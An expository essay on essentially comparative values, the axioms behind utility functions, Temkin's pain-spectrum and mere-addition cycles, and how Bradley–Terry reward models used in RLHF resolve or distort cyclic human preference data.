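# Essentially comparative values and whether an AI's objective can be a utility function

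## What a utility function requires, and what comparative values are

A value is essentially comparative if how good an outcome is, judged by that value, depends partly on the alternatives to it. The philosopher Larry Temkin introduced the term and argues that many familiar moral ideals have this form. Someone who holds such a value may judge A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. They may also rank A above B when those are the only options, but B above A when a third is available.

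Economists, decision theorists and many designers of AI systems instead represent values with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome one number, with higher numbers for better or preferred outcomes. Its counterpart in machine learning is a reward function, which assigns a number to a response or to each step of behaviour. Training pushes the system to maximize this number. A cleaning robot might earn one point for every square metre it cleans and lose fifty for every vase it breaks.

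One can start from preferences or from a utility function, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out. An economist usually takes a person's preferences as given and asks whether any utility function fits them. The robot's designer starts by assigning numbers to outcomes, which also ranks them. That ranking has the structure of the number line whether or not the values behind it do. In *Binary relations and preference modelling*, Bouyssou and Vincke (2007) find it striking how often analysts maximize such a function with little investigation of whether it suits the preferences it represents.

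### Which rankings have numbers

Completeness means that of any two options, one is at least as good as the other. (If each is at least as good as the other, they tie.) Many ordinary judgments fall short of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. If the two options were tied, a small improvement to either would settle the choice, as an extra cent would between two ten-dollar notes. But sparing one small carving at Giza would probably leave her as stuck as before. This is a preferential gap, in which neither option is preferred and the two are not equally good. Numbers have no such gaps, since if two numbers are not equal, one is larger.

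Transitivity means that if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. People rely on it constantly. Someone choosing among seven cars can test-drive two, drop the worse, test the winner against a third, and so on, finishing after six comparisons. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, an article drawn from a 2012 book of the same name, uses this example to show what would go wrong without transitivity. Suppose three of the cars form a cycle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Then a buyer choosing among those three in this way ends up with whichever car is tested last. Starting with A and B leads to C, while starting with B and C leads to A.

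A relation without cycles is acyclic, which is weaker than transitive. The judge of a baking contest might find the first cake better than the second and the second better than the third, yet have no preference between the first and the third. These judgments contain no cycle, but they aren't transitive. Ties can also fail to be transitive. The Stanford entry describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the cup before. The drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbours and rates them equal, but clearly prefers the cup with no sugar to the cup with 999 grains. If equally good cups get equal numbers, every cup gets the same number, so the first cannot score higher than the last. Numbers can still describe this drinker's preferences, but only with a margin of error, so that one cup counts as better than another only when their scores differ by more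 than the drinker can taste.

When the number of options is finite, a utility function can represent any preferences that are complete and transitive. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* proves this by defining u(x) as the number of options, including x itself, that x is at least as good as. Suppose somebody likes coffee best, then tea and juice equally, then water. Coffee is at least as good as all four drinks, so it scores 4. Tea and juice are each at least as good as tea, juice and water, so each scores 3. Water is at least as good as only itself, so it scores 1.

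The count always works. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so u(x) cannot be lower than u(y). If x is not at least as good as y, then by completeness y is at least as good as x, so y's count includes everything in x's count. It also includes y itself, which x's count leaves out, so u(y) is higher. The numbers therefore agree with the ranking on every pair. Conversely, any ranking that numbers represent must be complete and transitive, because "at least as great as" is complete and transitive among numbers.

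Only the order of these scores matters, so scores of 100, 7, 7 and 2 would describe the same taste in drinks. Economists call such a scale ordinal. Bouyssou and Vincke caution that the size of the difference between two scores on an ordinal scale depends on which numbers one chose.

This counting method fails when preferences form a cycle. If A is better than B, B is better than C and C is better than A, each option is at least as good as itself and one other, so all three score 2 and appear tied despite the three clear preferences. No other choice of numbers works either, because a utility function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), and no number is greater than itself. If ties are excluded, three options allow eight patterns of pairwise verdicts. Six are rankings, which a utility function can represent, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction.

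When there are infinitely many options, even a complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function. Bouyssou and Vincke give the example of pairs (x, y), where x is any real number and y is 0 or 1. The pair with the larger x is better, and if the x values are equal, the pair with the larger y is better. A utility function for this ranking would have to put u(x, 1) above u(x, 0) for every x, which opens a separate gap on the number line for each real number. The gaps do not overlap and each contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers, but there are fewer. Economists usually exclude such cases with a continuity condition, which requires that a preference that holds for every option in a converging sequence does not reverse at the limit.

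### What gambles add

An ordering of sure outcomes does not settle how to choose between risks. The standard treatment goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in 1944. They considered preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. The theorem that bears their names has four axioms:

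- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a chance p of X, and otherwise Z, is better than the same chance p of Y, and otherwise Z. This holds for any lottery Z and any p between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

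Preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of p(z) × u(z) over its outcomes z.

The last two axioms, independence and continuity, are less familiar. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, independence means that if one lottery ticket is better than another, it should stay better when a coin toss first decides whether the holder gets the ticket or a trip to Florida. Continuity is most demanding when one of the outcomes is terrible. It requires anyone who prefers ten dollars to five, and five dollars to death, to accept some small enough risk of death for the extra five dollars.

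The theorem adds a scale on which differences are meaningful. The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making Under Risk* assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any lottery, there is exactly one probability t at which the person is indifferent between that lottery and a gamble with chance t of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, and t is the lottery's utility. Suppose the best outcome is $10, the worst is nothing, and someone finds $4 for certain exactly as good as an even chance of $10. Then $4 has a utility of 0.5. An ordinal scale could assign it 0.9 instead, since that would keep the three sums in the same order. But an 80 per cent chance of $10 would then have a lower expected utility, 0.8, than the sure $4, and this person prefers the gamble. The scale resembles Celsius, where the zero and the size of a degree are conventions but one can still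 say that two differences in temperature are equal.

A utility function cannot represent cyclic preferences, even over lotteries. A certain outcome is a lottery that yields that outcome with probability 1, so a cycle of preferences among three certain outcomes already violates the transitivity axiom.

### Temkin's two views of goodness

Whether goodness itself has the structure that the axioms demand is a question for ethics. Temkin contrasts two pictures of it.

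On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features. To judge an outcome, one works out how well it does on each ideal that matters (equality, justice, freedom, well-being and so on) and combines the results. The combination can be complicated, because ideals may interact, but it never depends on any other outcome. The result is a degree of goodness, which in Temkin's example is 1,013 units, or something between 1,003 and 1,023 if goodness is imprecise.

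The view implies transitivity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A's number is higher than B's, and B's is higher than C's. A's number is therefore higher than C's, so A is better than C. The view also implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that how A compares with B does not depend on any third option. Each option's number depends only on that option, so adding or removing C does not change the numbers for A and B.

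The Internal Aspects View does not guarantee completeness, though. Temkin sets imprecise goodness aside for simplicity, but three outcomes could have ranges of goodness of 1,000–1,010, 1,008–1,018 and 1,016–1,026. If "better" means that one range lies wholly above another, it is still transitive, and the third outcome is better than the first. But the second is neither better nor worse than either of the others, and this would still be true if its range were raised by one unit. This is a preferential gap, and it would disappear if each outcome were assigned a single number.

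On the Essentially Comparative View, which factors matter in judging an outcome, and how much, can depend on the alternatives. There may be no fact about how good an outcome is by itself, or that fact may have no special importance in comparisons. This removes the reason to expect "better than" to be transitive. One set of factors may make A better than B, and another may make B better than C, while the factors relevant to comparing A and C favour C. Temkin's chief example is the spectrum argument, in which people weigh the intensity of pain against its duration differently for similar pains than for very different ones.

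The philosopher Richard Kraut gives a cleaner example in *Rethinking the Good*, a review of Temkin's book. Imagine a baseball league of three teams. A always beats B because its pitching is better, B always beats C because its batting is better, and C always beats A because it uses statistics to plan its strategy. If the better of two teams is the one that always wins, then A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, though nobody has misjudged any of the match-ups. Kraut observes that such a cycle requires at least three options. A cannot be both better and worse than B, because both questions are about the same pair, so the same standards apply.

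Real-life cycles are harder to establish. Temkin once had to choose between an $800 fireplace for the den, an $1,100 double-sided one that would also warm the study, and no fireplace. The double-sided one seemed worth the extra $300, and a fireplace seemed worth $800, but $1,100 seemed too much to pay for something the family would seldom use. Temkin came to think that the options really did form a cycle. Kraut finds it easier to believe that Temkin did not know how much use or pleasure each fireplace would bring, and thinks a sensible person would keep examining the options until they could rank them. Kraut's explanation seems the better one for the fireplace, but it does not apply to the baseball league, where no information is missing.

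Philosophers disagree about whether "better than" could fail to be transitive. John Broome, as Temkin reports, holds that transitivity is true in virtue of what the words mean. Michael Huemer agrees, and derives it from the claims that "x is better than y" means that x has a higher degree of goodness, and that a thing's degree of goodness is a property of that thing alone. But the second claim is nearly the Internal Aspects View, so someone drawn to the comparative view has no reason to grant it. Temkin allows that people may define "better" so that it must be transitive, but is concerned with a different sense, in which A is better than B if there is most reason, from an impartial standpoint, to rank A as more desirable, given everything relevant to that comparison. Whether this relation is transitive is a substantive question about the good. Temkin used to answer that it is not, but now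 calls those claims "too strong" and treats the arguments as impossibility results, which show that transitivity and several other attractive principles cannot all be true. Temkin does not know which should be given up. Kraut is less torn, and finds the supposed necessity of transitivity more doubtful than the other principles.

### Verdicts on pairs and rankings of menus

"Depends on the alternatives" can mean two things. It may mean that each pair of options is compared by whatever standards suit that pair. If A is better than B, it remains so whether or not C is available, and the only oddity is that the pairwise rankings may form a cycle. Or it may mean that the ranking of A and B changes with the menu, the set of available options, which is called menu-dependent value.

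Fixed verdicts in a cycle and menu-dependent value each violate a different principle that Temkin derives from the Internal Aspects View. Fixed verdicts in a cycle violate transitivity but respect the independence of irrelevant alternatives, since no third option affects how two others compare. Menu-dependent value violates this independence but can respect transitivity. The ranking on every menu can be complete and transitive, and a utility function can represent it, but the functions for different menus rank some of the same options differently.

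In the Stanford entry's standard example, Erna is a dinner guest, and the fruit bowl has only an apple left. She could take it, but to be polite she takes nothing. If the bowl had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. No fixed pair of numbers for "apple" and "nothing" yields both choices, even though they are neither cyclic nor irrational.

A change of menu can also alter a choice by giving the chooser new information. In another of the entry's examples, a visitor happily stays at a friend's house for tea, but leaves on the next visit when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The visitor may simply have learned something about the friend, in which case the visitor's underlying values need not be comparative.

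Temkin gives a case that does not involve evidence, using the Narrow Person-Affecting View, a principle about choices that determine who will exist. Roughly, people who will exist whatever one does should be as well off as possible, while one need only avoid harming people whose existence depends on the choice. An outcome harms people in this second group only if they would be better off in another available outcome. Suppose ten billion people live at a well-being level of 1,000. They could settle a second planet, which would raise their own level to 1,100 and create ten billion new people at 800, with lives well worth living. Compared with staying put, this plan benefits the existing people and harms nobody. Now add a third option, in which the same new people would live on a more hospitable planet at 1,100 but the original population would drop to 800. The first plan now harms each of the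 new people by 300 units, although the plan itself has not changed.

A single function can still cover such cases if we describe the outcomes more finely. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving an orange" can count as two outcomes with separate numbers. This is natural in Erna's case, because taking the last piece of fruit is rude and the new description captures that. But if every change of menu produces new outcomes, no outcome ever appears on two menus, and the independence of irrelevant alternatives holds only because it never applies. Temkin expects moves of this sort to bring practical and theoretical difficulties much like those of giving up transitivity.

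The two forms are hard to tell apart from someone's choices alone. *Theory of Choice* includes a consistency test, the weak axiom of revealed preference: if x is chosen when y is available, then whenever y is chosen from a menu that also contains x, x must be an acceptable choice too. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the axiom combines two assumptions, that choice rests on pairwise comparison and that the menu does not affect the underlying preference. Erna violates the second. But a person with fixed verdicts in a cycle also fails the test. Offered A, B and C, this person has no best option but must take something, say A. Offered only A and C, the person takes C. An observer could think that removing B changed how the person ranks A and C, although the person ranked C above A all along.

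## A cycle of judgments about pain, and what a single reward does to it

Temkin's best-known case for comparative value concerns pain. Each judgment in it compares two particular lives and doesn't depend on what other options are available, yet together the judgments form a cycle. The philosopher Stuart Rachels devised the first argument of this kind in 1993 after reading a 1987 article by Temkin, who credits him with the basic structure of all the later versions.

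### Two questions about pain

Temkin asks audiences two questions. One is which would be better for you or someone you love: a pain of a certain intensity for a certain time, or a slightly less intense pain for two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone picks the shorter, slightly stronger pain. People answer without being told how intense the pains are or how long they last, so Temkin concludes that they accept this judgment as a general truth about pains of any intensity.

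The other question compares two very long lives. One has 15 mosquito bites a month and, at some point, two years of the worst torture imaginable. A pill then erases all memory of the torture, which has no lasting effects. The other life has 16 mosquito bites a month and no torture. Nearly everyone picks the second life, no matter how long the two lives last.

When Temkin asked about forty people at a lecture in 2012, all of them gave the usual answer about the shorter pain, and all but one gave the usual answer about the torture. Temkin estimates that well over 95 per cent of the thousands of people asked over the years have given the usual answer to each question. The polls were informal and this figure is Temkin's impression, but if it is right and the same people answered both questions, at least 90 per cent gave both of the usual answers.

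The two answers conflict once a series of lives connects them. Every life in the series has 15 mosquito bites a month. The first also has two years of torture. The next has a slightly less intense pain for two, three or five times as long, and so on, until the pain is no worse than one extra mosquito bite a month and lasts for most of a very long life. According to the usual answer about shorter pains, each life is better than the one after it. By transitivity, the life with torture is better than the life with the extra bite, which most people find absurd.

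If the pain in the series doubles in duration at each of 50 steps, the last one lasts about two million billion years. In *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, Carlson quotes a version by Rachels that starts with one year of agony and multiplies the duration by 100 at each of 25 steps, ending at 10^50 years. Many people doubt that such a long life is a sensible test case. Temkin replies that similar arguments work with many people living at the same time, each suffering for an ordinary period.

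*Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox* (Binmore and Voorhoeve, 2003) shows that someone's preferences can satisfy Rachels's and Temkin's assumptions without forming a cycle. It compares their argument to the paradox of Achilles and the tortoise, in which a runner must cover infinitely many ever-smaller distances. Suppose the intensity of the pain drops from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, then to 56.25, with each drop half the size of the last. The intensity never falls below 50, so the series never reaches a mosquito bite. A cycle therefore needs a finite series that reaches the mosquito bite and gets worse at every step. Rachels's 25 steps have this form, so a defender of transitivity who ranks the torture last must deny that every step is a change for the worse.

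### The price of each way out

The argument's three premises cannot all be true. One is transitivity. Another, which Temkin calls the First Standard View, is that a more intense pain is better than a less intense one if the difference in intensity is small enough and the milder pain lasts long enough. The third, the Second Standard View, is that a pain with a serious effect on someone's life is worse than a pain with little effect on it, for virtually any duration of the milder pain. Temkin compares choosing which premise to reject to juggling too many fragile balls, where the juggler lets one drop, cannot bear to lose it, and lets go of another to save it.

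Each way out of the cycle has a drawback for a system that acts on such judgments. Total utilitarians give up the claim that no number of mosquito bites is as bad as torture. Suppose a reward function subtracts 1 for each mosquito bite and 1,000,000 for each day of torture. Two years of torture would subtract 730 million points, so a system that maximizes this reward would torture one person for two years to spare 731 million people a single bite each. A different ratio between the penalties would change only the number of people. Temkin offers a parallel case in which giving a great many people one lick of a lollipop each requires one innocent person to suffer years of agony and die alone. Temkin grants that the utilitarian position is consistent, but thinks that most people will reject it and will be right to do so.

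A designer could instead insist that the torture scores lowest, and give up the claim that a much longer pain is always worse than a slightly stronger one. If the last life in the series scores higher than the first, the score must rise at some step in between, though the designer can choose which. At that step, the system would choose to make a pain last five times as long in return for relief so slight that almost nobody would think it worthwhile.

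Giving up transitivity preserves both of the usual answers, but then no reward function can represent them. The system would have to compare options in pairs, and its choice would depend on the order of the comparisons, as the car buyer's did. Suppose it starts with the mosquito-bite life and moves to a neighbouring life whenever the neighbour is better. It would move through the whole series and finish at torture. If it then compared torture directly with the mosquito-bite life, it would return to the mosquito-bite life.

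Developers of language models seldom make this choice deliberately. They collect judgments about pairs of responses and fit a reward to them. The reward always ranks responses transitively, so if the judgments form a cycle, it has to contradict some of them, and which ones depends on the fitting procedure.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators read a prompt and two responses and pick the better one. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns from these choices to give each response a numerical reward. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high rewards.

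The Bradley–Terry model connects the numbers with the choices. It gives each option x a score r(x) and makes the chance of preferring x to y depend only on the difference in scores:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

Two options with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives an option a 73 per cent chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. The lead is the log-odds of winning. For example, an 88 per cent chance means odds of about 7.4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2.

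Training fits the scores by minimizing a penalty of log(1 + e^−d) for each comparison, where d is the score of the option the annotator chose minus the score of the one they rejected. If the chosen option is 2 points ahead, the penalty is only 0.13. If it is 2 points behind, the penalty is 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the rejected option's.

Chess federations fit much the same model with the Elo system, one game at a time. The winner of each game takes rating points from the loser, and takes more if the win was a surprise. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that this procedure has a single resting point, even when the players' results form cycles. The proof assumes that each pair of players has a fixed chance of being matched and that the pairings link all the players, directly or through others. At the resting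 point, the ratings correctly predict each player's total wins, but they may be badly wrong about individual match-ups.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Bradley–Terry reward, given unlimited data and a separate score for each response, ranks responses by how often they win, on average, against a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method. It favours responses that do reasonably well against everything over responses that win some contests by a wide margin. Under the usual reading of the model, annotators are also interchangeable, and any conflict between their answers is noise around a shared opinion.

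### Three pains and one reward

Let A be two years of torture, B a milder but much longer pain, and C an extra mosquito bite a month for a very long life. Suppose 88 per cent of annotators judge A better than B, 88 per cent judge B better than C, and 95 per cent judge C better than A. These judgments form a cycle, with log-odds of about 2, 2 and 3.

These numbers are invented. The ones for A over B and B over C are lower than Temkin's polls would suggest, because the example compresses a long series into two big steps, and people would probably agree less about big steps than about slight ones. The example also assumes that log-odds measure the strength of a judgment. In the Bradley–Terry model, near-unanimity implies a large difference, but people can agree unanimously that one thing is very slightly better than another.

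Suppose first that the annotators compare all three pairs equally often. Across its two comparisons, A's expected number of wins is 0.88 + 0.05 = 0.93, B's is 0.12 + 0.88 = 1.00, and C's is 0.95 + 0.12 = 1.07. The fitted rewards must reproduce these totals. Setting B's reward to 0 gives about −0.1 for A and 0.1 for C. The rewards are nearly equal, and they rank C first, B second and A last. This ranking keeps the judgment that mosquito bites are better than torture but reverses the other two.

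Now suppose that the annotators compare only neighbouring pairs, A with B and B with C. Rewards of 2 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C match these judgments perfectly, but they rank torture as the best outcome. The reward model also predicts that 98 per cent of people would prefer torture to the mosquito bites, although nobody compared the two.

| Judgment | Annotators who agree | Prediction if all pairs are equally common | Prediction if only neighbours are compared |
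|---|---|---|---|
| A better than B | 88% | 48% | 88% |
| B better than C | 88% | 48% | 88% |
| C better than A | 95% | 55% | 2% |

The annotators' opinions are the same in both cases, and only the choice of comparisons differs. If a different pair is left out, the model reverses a different judgment. Without the comparison of B and C, the ranking is C, A, B, and the model predicts that 99 per cent would prefer C to B. Without the comparison of A and B, the ranking is B, C, A, and the model predicts that 99 per cent would prefer B to A.

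Hamilton and colleagues prove the general result. If no set of ratings has differences that exactly match the log-odds, then at least two ways of pairing the players lead to different final ratings. Their proof uses pairings that link all the players without forming a loop, as the neighbouring pairs do here. The ratings then fit perfectly, because each one is the sum of the log-odds along the only path to that player. The final ratings depend on the pairing because different paths give different sums.

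A smaller change than leaving out a pair can reverse the ranking and put torture first. When all pairs are equally common, a third of the comparisons are between A and C. The ranking reverses if that share falls below about 30 per cent and the rest is split evenly between the neighbouring pairs. Adding a second pain that is practically identical to B can have the same effect. If all pairs of the four options are compared equally often, the ranking becomes A, B, C, because A now has two rivals that it usually beats. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular danger for language models, which tend to produce many paraphrases of one answer. The number of paraphrases can change the rewards even though it may have little to do with what people value.

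Many developers also replace each split vote with the majority's verdict before fitting, according to Halpern and colleagues. In the three-pain example, each option beats one of the others and loses to the other, so the fitted rewards are equal if all pairs are equally common. The reward then contains no information about any of the three judgments, although at least 88 per cent of annotators agreed on each.

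The next stage of training can magnify the small differences between nearly equal rewards. In the idealized form that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(β × reward), where β sets how strongly the rewards affect the probabilities. Suppose a system starts out equally likely to choose A, B or C, with the rewards from equal sampling. When β is 1, it becomes about 1.2 times as likely to choose C as A. When β is 50, it becomes about 15,000 times as likely to choose C as A, and about 120 times as likely to choose B as A, although 88 per cent of annotators thought A was better than B.

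No other ranking would have agreed with all three judgments. Spreading confidence over several rankings does not help much either, because the system's confidences in the three judgments could then add up to at most 200%, while the annotators' percentages add up to 271%. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, turned limits of this kind into a general bound.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

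A standard piece of mathematics measures how much of a set of judgments a single scale can hold. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues use it to study games such as poker and rock-paper-scissors, where there may be no best player. They start with a score s(x, y) for each pair, which is positive if x tends to beat y and changes sign if the two swap places. Log-odds are one such score. Every set of scores is the sum of two parts:

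- A transitive part, f(x) − f(y), where f(x) is x's average score against all the options, including a zero against itself.
- A cyclic part, which is whatever remains. In this part, each option's wins and losses cancel out exactly.

For the three pains, A scores 2 against B and −3 against C, so its average is (0 + 2 − 3)/3 = −1/3. B's average is (−2 + 0 + 2)/3 = 0, and C's is (3 − 2 + 0)/3 = 1/3. The transitive part therefore ranks C above B and B above A, as the Bradley–Terry fit did with equal sampling. (The gaps are larger than in that fit, because the Bradley–Terry model matches win rates rather than log-odds.)

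The table shows the split for each judgment.

| Judgment | Score | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better than B | 2 | −1/3 | 7/3 |
| B better than C | 2 | −1/3 | 7/3 |
| C better than A | 3 | 2/3 | 7/3 |

The scores around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. Differences between rewards always add up to 0 around a loop, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. The cyclic part must therefore account for all 7 points, and since it is the same for every pair, it is 7/3 for each.

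The two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up to the square of the whole. The squared scores total 4 + 4 + 9 = 17, of which the cyclic part accounts for 49/3, or about 96 per cent. A single scale loses the cyclic part and keeps only the other 4 per cent. The result does not depend much on using log-odds. Balduzzi and colleagues also allow a score equal to the chance of winning minus one half, and with that score the loss is about 99 per cent.

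Judgments can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. Suppose that the 95 per cent had preferred A to C instead. All three judgments would then agree with the ranking A, B, C, but the log-odds of A over C would be 3, whereas a perfect fit would require 2 + 2 = 4. The cyclic part would account for about 2 per cent of the squared score. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes real-world games in its subtitle as transitive but not additive. Anyone looking for cycles therefore has to check the direction of the judgments as well as the size of the cyclic part.

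A good fit doesn't rule out a cycle either. When annotators compare only A with B and B with C, the rewards fit the data perfectly whether or not there is a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues note that a player who seems outclassed could always belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. In the pain example, the only way to find the cycle is to ask people to compare torture with mosquito bites.

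A developer who finds a large cyclic part could train a model that keeps it alongside the reward, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. More commonly, developers remove the cycles from the data.

### Correcting the judgments instead

Skywork AI trained Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of eight reward models, with the Bradley–Terry method alone. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, began with 40 million publicly available comparisons and used 26 million. They acknowledge that human preferences are often intransitive, and say that cycles typically come from near-ties between answers that differ mainly in style, subjective tasks with several defensible answers, and conflicts between groups of annotators.

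Their pipeline deals with cycles by checking each comparison against a "gold" reward model, trained on comparisons that human annotators had verified. The annotators followed a strict protocol and used search engines and language models to check facts and code. The team kept an unverified comparison only if its label agreed with the gold model and also with either a panel of language models or their best other reward model. Liu and colleagues write that where labels form cycles that contradict the gold model, the offending judgments are "corrected or down-weighted". They correct a comparison by swapping the preferred and rejected responses.

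If the gold model gives each response a single score, as the pipeline's other reward models do, then no cycle can survive this filter, whatever its cause. Every remaining label agrees with the same set of scores, and scores cannot form a cycle. Which judgments are lost depends on how the gold model ranks the options. In the three-pain example, a gold model trained only on neighbouring pairs would rank torture first, so the filter would discard or reverse the judgment that mosquito bites are better than torture, the one people agree on most. If the gold model were trained on all pairs equally, the filter would remove the other two judgments instead.

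There is good evidence that the filter mostly removed mistakes from the data Liu and colleagues had. When people checked a random sample of its decisions, they agreed with 86 per cent of the decisions to keep a label and 92 per cent of the decisions to reverse one. If the filter had often reversed sincere judgments, the checkers should have disagreed more often. Adding the reversed comparisons to the training data also raised the largest Llama-based model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. This is weaker evidence, because a reward model scored on separate pairs gets no credit for representing a cycle.

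The make-up of the data helps to explain these results. About 73 per cent of the comparisons involve requests for information or help with code, and the team classifies about three-quarters of all comparisons as objective. If two annotators disagree about an objective question, such as whether a program runs, at least one of them is wrong. Annotators without language models matched the verified labels on 81 per cent of objective comparisons and 76 per cent of subjective ones. The full method, in which verified examples guide a panel of language models, matched them on 93 and 84 per cent respectively.

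Liu and colleagues acknowledge that not all the discarded comparisons are incorrect or useless, and that an annotation protocol with fixed guidelines may miss minority preferences. They chose the Bradley–Terry model mainly because it is simple and makes their results comparable with other work, and they suggest that the same data could train models that represent intransitive preferences. But such a model could learn little about cycles from data already filtered using a single set of scores.

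### Is the cycle a mistake?

The natural defence of this filtering is that it removes error and leaves people's values intact. On this view, nobody really values things in a cycle, so a reward that breaks the cycle is closer to what people want than their raw answers are. The defence can attribute the cyclic answers to random error or to a systematic bias.

In *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that error is the best explanation of any particular cycle in our moral intuitions. Even if the moral truth contains many real cycles, he argues, our moral judgment is too unreliable to distinguish them from mistakes. He expects the same explanation to work outside morality. If researchers asked random people to compare random pairs of charities, foods or films, he thinks mostly transitive preferences plus some mistakes would explain any cycles they found.

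This is plausible for films, but random error does not fit the pain case. Suppose each person has a transitive ranking and answers each question correctly more often than not. Anyone who gives a full cycle has made at least one mistake, so on average fewer than half of people should give any particular cycle. Temkin's estimates imply that at least 90 per cent do. The polls are an imperfect test because Temkin asked a general question about slightly milder pains instead of going through the series step by step. Some people might reject a step if they had to consider it on its own. Still, with agreement this high, any mistake would have to be one that nearly everyone makes in the same direction.

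In *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample to the acyclicity of "better than"*, Voorhoeve (2007) proposes a mistake of that kind. When two options are similar in one respect and very different in another, people often ignore the similar respect and decide by the different one. Two neighbouring pains have almost the same intensity but very different durations, so people pick the shorter pain. Torture and a mosquito bite also differ enormously in intensity, so this shortcut doesn't apply and people have to judge in some other way. Someone who decides like this can make every judgment in the cycle without having cyclical values. Each small difference in intensity seems negligible, although together they make up the difference between torture and a mosquito bite. Voorhoeve concludes that the judgments are suspect and are not sufficient grounds to reject acyclicity.

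Temkin describes almost the same pattern. People compare neighbouring pains by roughly multiplying intensity by duration and preferring the smaller total, but when they compare torture with mosquito bites, they consider how each would affect a life and disregard the totals. Temkin thinks each standard is appropriate for its own kind of comparison. Since the two accounts predict the same answers to the original questions, more polls of the same kind would not decide between them, though other evidence could.

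The first requirement is to collect all the judgments in a cycle from the same person, because pooled judgments can form a cycle even if every individual is consistent. If a third of annotators rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This cycle comes from disagreement between people, so it is neither a mistake nor a comparative value. Researchers often can't tell from preference data whether a cycle is pooled or one person's, because each annotator judges only a few scattered pairs. Asking the same person again some weeks later would help distinguish a settled judgment from a slip.

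If Voorhoeve is right that people ignore a difference in intensity because it looks small, then making it look larger should change their answers. Researchers could describe the same two pains on a 10-point scale and on a 1,000-point scale, or show both pains within the whole series from torture to mosquito bite. If many people then stopped choosing the shorter pain at some point in the series, the cycle would seem to result from how the pains were presented. If they still chose the shorter pain at every step and ranked torture last, Voorhoeve's explanation would be weaker.

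Another test is to show people their own cycle and let them revise it. People who have made a slip can usually find it. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets two totals, for example, can go back and find the wrong figure. If most people withdrew the same judgment after thinking it over, a developer would have a reason to correct that judgment in particular. So far, reflection has not produced such agreement about the pains. Temkin is still undecided after decades of work, and reports that others are deeply divided. This disagreement is weaker evidence for comparative value than it may seem, since a bias can survive reflection, as many optical illusions do. But it leaves a developer with no agreed correction. A filter will still discard one of the judgments, and which one will depend on the comparisons that happened to go into the gold model.

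## When the ranking changes with the options on offer

Unlike the cycle of judgments about pain, some cycles may arise because each judgment holds only for a particular set of options. The best-known candidate is the mere addition paradox, a puzzle about population size from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*.

### Three populations and three menus

Course notes from Pomona College (2021) set out the paradox with numbers. Population A has 100 people, each with a quality of life of 1.0. A+ has the same 100 people and another 100 at 0.4, whose lives are less good but still worth living. In B, all 200 people are at 0.8.

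| Population | People | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| A+ | 100 at 1.0 and 100 at 0.4 | 140 | 0.7 |
| B | 200 at 0.8 | 160 | 0.8 |

A+ seems no worse than A, because it only adds worthwhile lives and affects nobody else. B seems better than A+, because it has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. Yet many people think A is better than B, because everyone in A has a better life. Even if a drop from 1.0 to 0.8 seems small, repeating the two steps leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit gave the name "repugnant conclusion" to the claim that such a population would be better than A.

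Temkin holds that A+ is at least as good as A, and that in some versions of the case it is strictly better. Taking the strict version, the philosopher Toby Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, attaches to each verdict the menu it belongs to:

- A >{A, B} B
- B >{A+, B} A+
- A+ >{A, A+} A

The top line means that A is better than B when A and B are the only options.

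Temkin thinks the menu matters because whether an inequality is objectionable depends on the alternatives. On his view, the inequality in A+ counts against it in a comparison with B, where the worse-off people could have been better off, but not in a comparison with A, where they would not exist.

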